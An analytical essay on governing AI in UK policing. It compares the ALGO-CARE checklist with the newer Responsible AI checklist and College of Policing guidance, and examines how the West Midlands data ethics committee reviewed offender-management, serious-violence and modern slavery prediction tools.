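Oswald is the main link between the two checklists. PROBabLE Futures, a four-year, £3.4 million research project on AI in law enforcement led by Northumbria University, developed the new one with the NPCC's AI portfolio. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) lists Oswald first among the new checklist's four authors. None of the other three wrote ALGO-CARE. Oswald was also among the researchers who responded for the project to the College's consultation on the two APPs, according to PROBabLE Futures' *Publications and News Coverage*.

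The police had a larger role in the Responsible AI checklist than in ALGO-CARE. The NPCC worked on the checklist from the start and circulated it to forces, whereas it had approved ALGO-CARE after Durham staff helped to write it.

The new checklist puts more weight than ALGO-CARE on whether a force needs AI at all. In *Beyond Responsible AI*, an article for the Society of Evidence Based Policing, Bland explains that it is for deciding whether a force should use a tool, rather than whether it could. ALGO-CARE also allowed a force to decide against using a tool, but most of its questions assume that the force already has one in mind.

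This difference could matter for tools like HART. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 community representatives, police officers and academics to rate 13 uses of AI in policing. All four groups that recorded a verdict on individual risk assessment rated it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself more than to how forces carried it out. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on race, so the workshop does not measure public opinion, but it shows that some people would reject such a tool before considering its error rates.

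The new checklist also comes with case studies, which give examples of product features and results that count as red, orange or green flags. Under ALGO-CARE, each force had to decide what counted as a bad answer. The College describes the new checklist as a living document that will be updated periodically.

Some of ALGO-CARE's questions now have their closest counterparts in the APPs, the supplier guidance or the NPCC's strategy, so this comparison includes them:

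| Part | ALGO-CARE | Counterpart in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | Does an officer still decide? | Under the Data ethics APP, humans are responsible for decisions. The College of Policing wants them trained in the tool's limits and possible biases. |
| Lawful | Is the tool necessary, proportionate and an improvement? | The Responsible AI checklist covers lawfulness and proportionality. The College of Policing wants tests to show a benefit before full use. |
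| Granularity | Are the data sound, or too broadly grouped? | The College of Policing tells forces to test tools on different demographic groups. |
| Ownership | Who controls the code and data? | The College of Policing advises forces to assess intellectual property, request open source and avoid dependence on one supplier. |
| Challengeable | How will the force audit the tool and notify people? | The College of Policing wants people told about the tool and able to see the data used, seek an explanation and challenge the result. |
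| Accuracy | Can the force justify the error rates? | The Responsible AI checklist covers technical validity and whether the tool supports accurate, relevant decisions. The College of Policing tells forces to retest bought tools on their own data. |
| Responsible | Is the tool fair, ethical and in the public interest? | The Responsible AI checklist asks whether AI is a proportionate answer to the problem. An ethics committee can use the answers in its scrutiny. |
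| Explainable | Can the force explain the factors behind a result? | The NPCC's strategy, as techUK summarises it, calls for outputs that a human can understand. |

The APP improves on ALGO-CARE most clearly under "Challengeable". ALGO-CARE called for notification only "as appropriate", while the APP would have entitled a suspect in Durham to ask which facts HART had used and to dispute them. But the APP uses "should" throughout, so it is guidance to the force and does not itself give the suspect a right enforceable in court.

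The APP is also stricter about evidence. Before full deployment, tests should show that a tool is accurate and effective, and that it "works better than existing approaches and/or delivers a new policing capability". Accepting a new capability as an alternative to better results weakens the test considerably. When HART went into use, Durham could not have shown that it worked better than existing approaches, but it might have met the condition by arguing that a statistical forecast in custody was a new capability.

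In late May 2026, the APP's *Engage* chapter still gave an outdated version of the rules on automated decisions in the Data Protection Act 2018, without the changes Parliament made in 2025.

### How much force the new guidance has

Bland writes that the Responsible AI checklist is now part of procurement guidance and "increasingly a condition of funding". This gives forces a practical reason to follow it that ALGO-CARE's endorsement did not. But Bland also points out that forces buy most of their AI locally, without central money, so much of it falls outside any funding condition. Where the condition does apply, it governs the decision to start using a tool. Bland argues that policing still lacks a systematic way to learn whether tools then help solve the problems they were bought for.

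The final decision to deploy AI also rests with the local chief constable, according to the College of Policing's *Governance* page, which describes independent scrutiny as vital but advisory.

Recommending that police forces be transparent can have little effect. In the APP, the College tells project leads to publish a report on every algorithmic tool that meets the government's criteria. Jorgensen and colleagues found that forces had published only two such reports as of 2025. The APP was new then, but the government's reporting standard was older, and forces had no legal duty to follow it.

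A new national centre, PoliceAI, may improve on this. The NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* (2026) announced its formal launch on 10 June 2026, with £75 million from the Home Office over three years and about 50 staff. The College hosts the centre, which will test AI tools and roll them out for all 43 forces. The centre is also developing a public register of how forces use AI. A first version is expected in autumn 2026, eight years after the Commons committee recommended a similar list for government.

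The launch announcement, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, does not mention ALGO-CARE. It lists the covenant, the Responsible AI checklist and a "Police Problem Book" of suitable uses as the NPCC's tools for responsible AI. PoliceAI grew out of the NPCC portfolio that helped to develop that checklist, so the organisation promoting AI to forces also helped to create the test they apply to it, much as with ALGO-CARE and HART.

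### Tools that write

PoliceAI's first projects include software that prepares and checks case files, a very different task from sorting suspects into three bands. Relins and Birks argue that police guidance still relies on safeguards designed for tools that do one narrow task. A force can count how often a model like HART is wrong, because each forecast either comes true or does not. A general-purpose language model can write a summary that omits a vital fact even though every sentence is true, and a single error rate would not capture that.

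They consider the Responsible AI checklist a serious attempt to address the problem, but do not think that expert evaluation and human review can solve it. An officer can find what a summary has left out only by reading the original material, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. They therefore want police to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for particular policing tasks. They also want an independent regulator to decide when the evidence is good enough.

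The argument about human review is convincing for long or complicated files. The argument about accuracy is overstated, because a force can check a sample of summaries against the files and count the invented and missing facts. The percentages of false positives and false negatives that ALGO-CARE requires are not well suited to a tool that writes summaries. But its questions about legal basis, control of the software and telling people that a tool has influenced their case apply to a language model as much as to a random forest.

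## Has ALGO-CARE changed what police forces do?

No study compares police forces that used ALGO-CARE with forces that did not, so the evidence for its effect comes from individual projects. The two strongest cases are from the West Midlands, where the police force delayed the pilot of a tool for managing known offenders, and developers abandoned a tool for predicting serious violence.

Both went before the same data ethics committee. The region's police and crime commissioner set it up in 2019 to review the work of the force's Data Analytics Lab, a team of data scientists. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, describe the committee as purely advisory. It can recommend approval, changes or rejection, or ask for more information, but the chief constable decides. Oswald has chaired the committee from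 the start. Grace was a member from the first meeting and became vice-chair in June 2019.

### The offender-management tool

The first tool was meant for officers who supervise offenders. One part scored the harm a person had already done, and the other predicted who would move on to more serious crime within two years. According to Sheffield Hallam University, the tool would have used data on more than 400,000 offenders to pick out 8,000 "high harm" ones for intervention.

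The university credits ALGO-CARE with delaying the tool. It says the committee used the checklist to show that the legal position of older records was unclear, and that the force postponed the pilot until it could clarify the ethics and safeguards. The Lab's lead data scientist said that the committee, through Grace, had questioned the age of the data. The Lab then applied the existing rules on managing police information, which removed "a large number of individuals" from the analysis.

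The committee's papers confirm the concern about old data, but they don't make clear what part the checklist played in it. At the first formal meeting, in April 2019, members voted unanimously to ask for more information. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes* (2019) list worries including old data, records about young people, and intelligence that might implicate someone merely for knowing an offender. Members also objected to records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing, and noticed that the Lab had supplied no privacy impact assessment.

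ALGO-CARE covers most of this, but it does not appear in the minutes, and Sheffield Hallam dates the force's wider use of the checklist to the following summer. But Grace, who co-wrote the checklist, was at the April meeting and agreed to circulate a summary of the legal issues. Its concerns probably reached the project through him, before anyone at the Lab had to fill in a form. The rules under which the old records were removed existed before ALGO-CARE, and the force should have been applying them anyway.

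By July the Lab was planning to rebuild the model. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes* (2019) for the July meeting record the practical problem that officers were managing about 6,000 offenders, while the data produced roughly 48,000. The committee asked for detailed advice on human rights and, eventually, a randomised trial.

Some of the committee's advice clearly changed the tool. Oswald and colleagues confirmed from the briefing papers that the Lab had removed stop-and-search records where officers found nothing. A police interviewee said this had not made the model less accurate. After a question from the committee, the Lab also tested whether the remaining data could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity, and concluded that they could not.

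In a test version that ran from September 2021 to April 2022, only 38% of the people the tool flagged as moving towards high-harm crime did so. Of the people who did not move towards high-harm crime, the tool correctly left 93% unflagged. These figures imply that only about 5% of the offenders moved towards high-harm crime, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the tool. The Lab's own evaluation found that offender managers made little use of the prediction, though it might help in borderline cases. In early results, a version rebuilt in 2022 improved significantly on the 38% figure.

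The committee received that evaluation in November 2022, and Oswald and colleagues found no record that it commented on the fall in precision, the share of flagged people whom the tool had flagged correctly. It concentrated on the Lab's proposal to include people whom officers suspected but lacked the evidence to charge, whether or not they had offended before. West Midlands Police's *RFSDi/IOM Model Clarification about the potential use of suspect data* (2023) explains that officers were frustrated that the tool counted only offences that had led to a charge. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2023) describe members as "uneasy" about the proposal. In 2019, they had welcomed the exclusion of people who were only suspects. They were still discussing the proposal in June 2024, nineteen months after the Lab had brought it to them.

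### The serious-violence tool

The second tool came from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a Home Office-funded project led by West Midlands Police to build analytic tools for several forces. The tool was meant to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) contains the developers' completed ALGO-CARE questionnaire, which is direct evidence of how a police project used the checklist.

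The developers answered that they had found no significant problems with the data. They said the effect on privacy was minimal because the police already held the information, and that wrong forecasts would "have minimal impact on individual rights". In tests on later data, 54% of the people flagged in the West Midlands and 74% of those flagged in West Yorkshire went on to commit such an offence. The developers justified the false positives by saying that nobody can predict crime with full accuracy, and left the analysis of false negatives for later. They also cited experimental proportionality, an idea from the paper that introduced ALGO-CARE, as a reason to deploy the tool.

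The committee met on 27 November 2019, a week after the date on the paper, with Oswald in the chair and Grace absent. It voted unanimously to withhold approval and ask for more information. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2019), members had seen no legal advice on the model and no data protection assessment specific to it. Almost all of them thought 54% was very low.

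The officer presenting the tool had a fair answer on accuracy. The data covered about 2.4 million people, of whom roughly 1,300 would commit a first offence of this kind. If more than half the people on a list did so, the list would be about a thousand times better than picking names at random. But police do not pick names at random now. Members asked how many of the people on the list officers already considered high risk, and NDAS had not finished checking. The tool would also have missed most future offenders, because forces could work with perhaps 100 to 150 people. If 54% of the people on a list of 150 went on to offend, it would include only about 80 of the 1,300.

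All these calculations were based on a faulty model. By May 2020, NDAS had told the committee that coding errors made the tool unviable. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) papers, one member called this "a stark reminder" of the risks but praised the team for evaluating its own work. A police interviewee later told Oswald and colleagues that the true figure was "much, much less" than 54%.

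The developers' own testing found the fault. Sheffield Hallam says that ALGO-CARE's accuracy requirements helped NDAS realise that the tool was unreliable, and made it disclose this openly. The claim that they helped NDAS realise this is hard to reconcile with the questionnaire, in which NDAS answered the accuracy questions and concluded that the tool should go ahead. The questionnaire also shows that the team was already planning another technical evaluation before the committee met. The claim about disclosure is more plausible, because the questionnaire put the 54% figure in front of outsiders who could object to it, though NDAS might have reported the figure without a checklist.

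The committee probably helped to end the project. The police interviewee said that NDAS had shelved it "partly as a result" of the committee's objections. In November 2021, NDAS gave a different reason, writing that it had paused the tool because it involved predictive analytics. Its statement appears in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's paper *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022). The two explanations are compatible, but the checklist is not the main cause in either.

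The 2021 paper proposed a separate tool for violent crime that made no predictions but still sorted people into categories. "High Harm" meant the top 10% of people involved in violence, ranked by the severity of their offences, with more weight on recent ones. Another category, "Connected", labelled people by association. It covered people whom police had never suspected of violence but who had been a suspect or offender in some other crime and had a direct link to someone recently involved in violence. NDAS filled in the ALGO-CARE questions for this tool as well, so the checklist had evidently become part of the project's routine.

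In 2020, the committee allowed another NDAS tool, for finding cases of modern slavery, to proceed with minor amendments. The exchange over its error rates shows that reviewers may learn little from a percentage alone. NDAS said that the tool's recall, the share of real cases that it found, was 60.6%, but also that it missed 17.02% of cases. By NDAS's own definition of recall, the tool missed 39.4%, so the 17.02% may have been a share of some other total. The committee recommended stating how many people the tool would identify in a given population, how many of those would be wrongly identified, and how many people it would miss. That is much clearer than ALGO-CARE's question about whether the "percentage" of errors is justified.

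The modern slavery tool was in use in South Yorkshire and then the West Midlands until NDAS's funding ended in September 2022. The team then closed the project and deleted the data, though the force kept the code.

### The study of the committee

The 2024 study is the fullest research on how this review worked in practice. Over six months, Oswald and colleagues interviewed ten committee members, six people from the Lab and the police, and ten representatives of community groups. They also analysed the committee's papers and inspected two of the Lab's tools, the offender-management model and a planner that forecasts monthly demand from different types of crime.

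They concluded that the committee did influence projects. One police interviewee could not recall dismissing any of its recommendations, and a committee member said that numerous projects had stopped after review. Staff at the Lab had also begun to warn colleagues about how the committee would react to a proposal, an effect that would not appear in any minutes. The most convincing testimony comes from a police interviewee who disliked the committee's influence and complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for permission that the committee had no power to give.

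Others were less sure. One committee member thought the Lab sometimes revised a project without fixing the problem, and another could not tell whether the review made a real difference or was "tick-box compliance". Neither the minutes nor any other public document systematically records whether the police followed the advice on each project. There was no clear procedure for bringing a tool back to the committee once officers were using it. Most of the community representatives did not know the committee existed.

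Oswald co-wrote the checklist, chaired the committee and led the study, so she was in effect evaluating her own work. Claire Paterson-Young, the study's second author, was also a committee member. The team recruited interviewees through the commissioner's office and professional contacts. The findings still have some value, and the study openly reports results that reflect badly on the committee, including the committee's silence about the 38%. But interviewees who thought the committee was a waste of time may have been reluctant to say so to its chair's research team.

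The study also assessed the committee, not ALGO-CARE. Its discussion of whether a structured framework could improve the reviews mentions only two, both newer frameworks from 2023 that Oswald co-wrote.

Sheffield Hallam had a more direct interest in a favourable account, because the influence of its research was being graded in the national exercise. The university's evidence is largely the committee's minutes and testimonials from police and officials who had worked with Grace. The testimonials are useful evidence of what people at the Lab did, such as applying the rules on old records, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the checklist.

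### Problems with the checklist and problems with the tools

The serious-violence questionnaire shows a basic weakness of ALGO-CARE, which is that the people who want to use a tool answer the questions about it. They can answer sincerely and still be wrong, as NDAS was about its faulty model. The best defence of the checklist is that written answers give others something to challenge, and in this case the committee challenged them within a week.

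That reply depends on the force having a committee. Oswald and colleagues knew of specialist data ethics bodies only in West Midlands, Essex, Thames Valley and Hampshire, and Scotland. Of the nine forces that Sheffield Hallam says built ALGO-CARE into their work, only West Midlands and Essex are on that list. The university does not say who checked the answers in the other seven.

Because the checklist sets no thresholds, reviewers can also be inconsistent. The committee objected strongly to a precision of 54% in one tool, but apparently said nothing about 38% in another. The same precision need not be acceptable for both, since the tools had different purposes and the second was already in testing with officers who mostly ignored its predictions. Still, the committee should at least have recorded why it let the lower figure pass, which ALGO-CARE did not require.

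Follow-up after launch was also poor, but this was less a fault of the checklist, which includes a question about how a force will audit a tool in use. The force and the committee never set a timetable for those audits, and a Lab interviewee knew of no specific requirement to return after a project had been through review.

The public still has trouble finding out which tools police forces use. In December 2025, West Midlands Police said in response to a freedom of information request that it was using four machine-learning models. It referred the requester to the ethics panel's published papers for details of its projects, giving as an example a February 2023 report on vehicle theft. The force is more open than most, but minutes of committee discussions from years ago don't reliably show what officers use now.

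Some committee members criticised the legal test at the centre of the "Lawful" questions. One called talk of necessity and proportionality "a ritual incantation", and another found human rights too broad to settle disagreements about a particular tool. Police have to apply the test whether or not they use ALGO-CARE, so removing the questions would achieve nothing. More usefully, several members complained that they often did not know what officers would do with a tool's results. Nobody can judge whether an intrusion is proportionate without knowing whether a high score leads to an offer of drug treatment or a police visit.

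Other objections are to police prediction itself rather than to ALGO-CARE. One community representative said that such tools put everyone under suspicion. After the coding errors were discovered, the committee asked NDAS to consider whether police data could support predictions of violence at all. In 2020, the Lab tried to predict violence from reports of community tension and found that this was not possible "with any meaningful degree of accuracy", according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020).

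A defender of the checklist can say that it leaves a force free to reach the same conclusion about any tool and that reviewers in the West Midlands have kept asking hard questions. In 2023, the ethics committee there withheld its advice on a model for estimating the future risk from stalkers because it feared many false positives and false negatives, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee recommendations* (2023). But ALGO-CARE is applied to one tool at a time, so a force could answer every question for each new model without ever discussing how many people it should be scoring.
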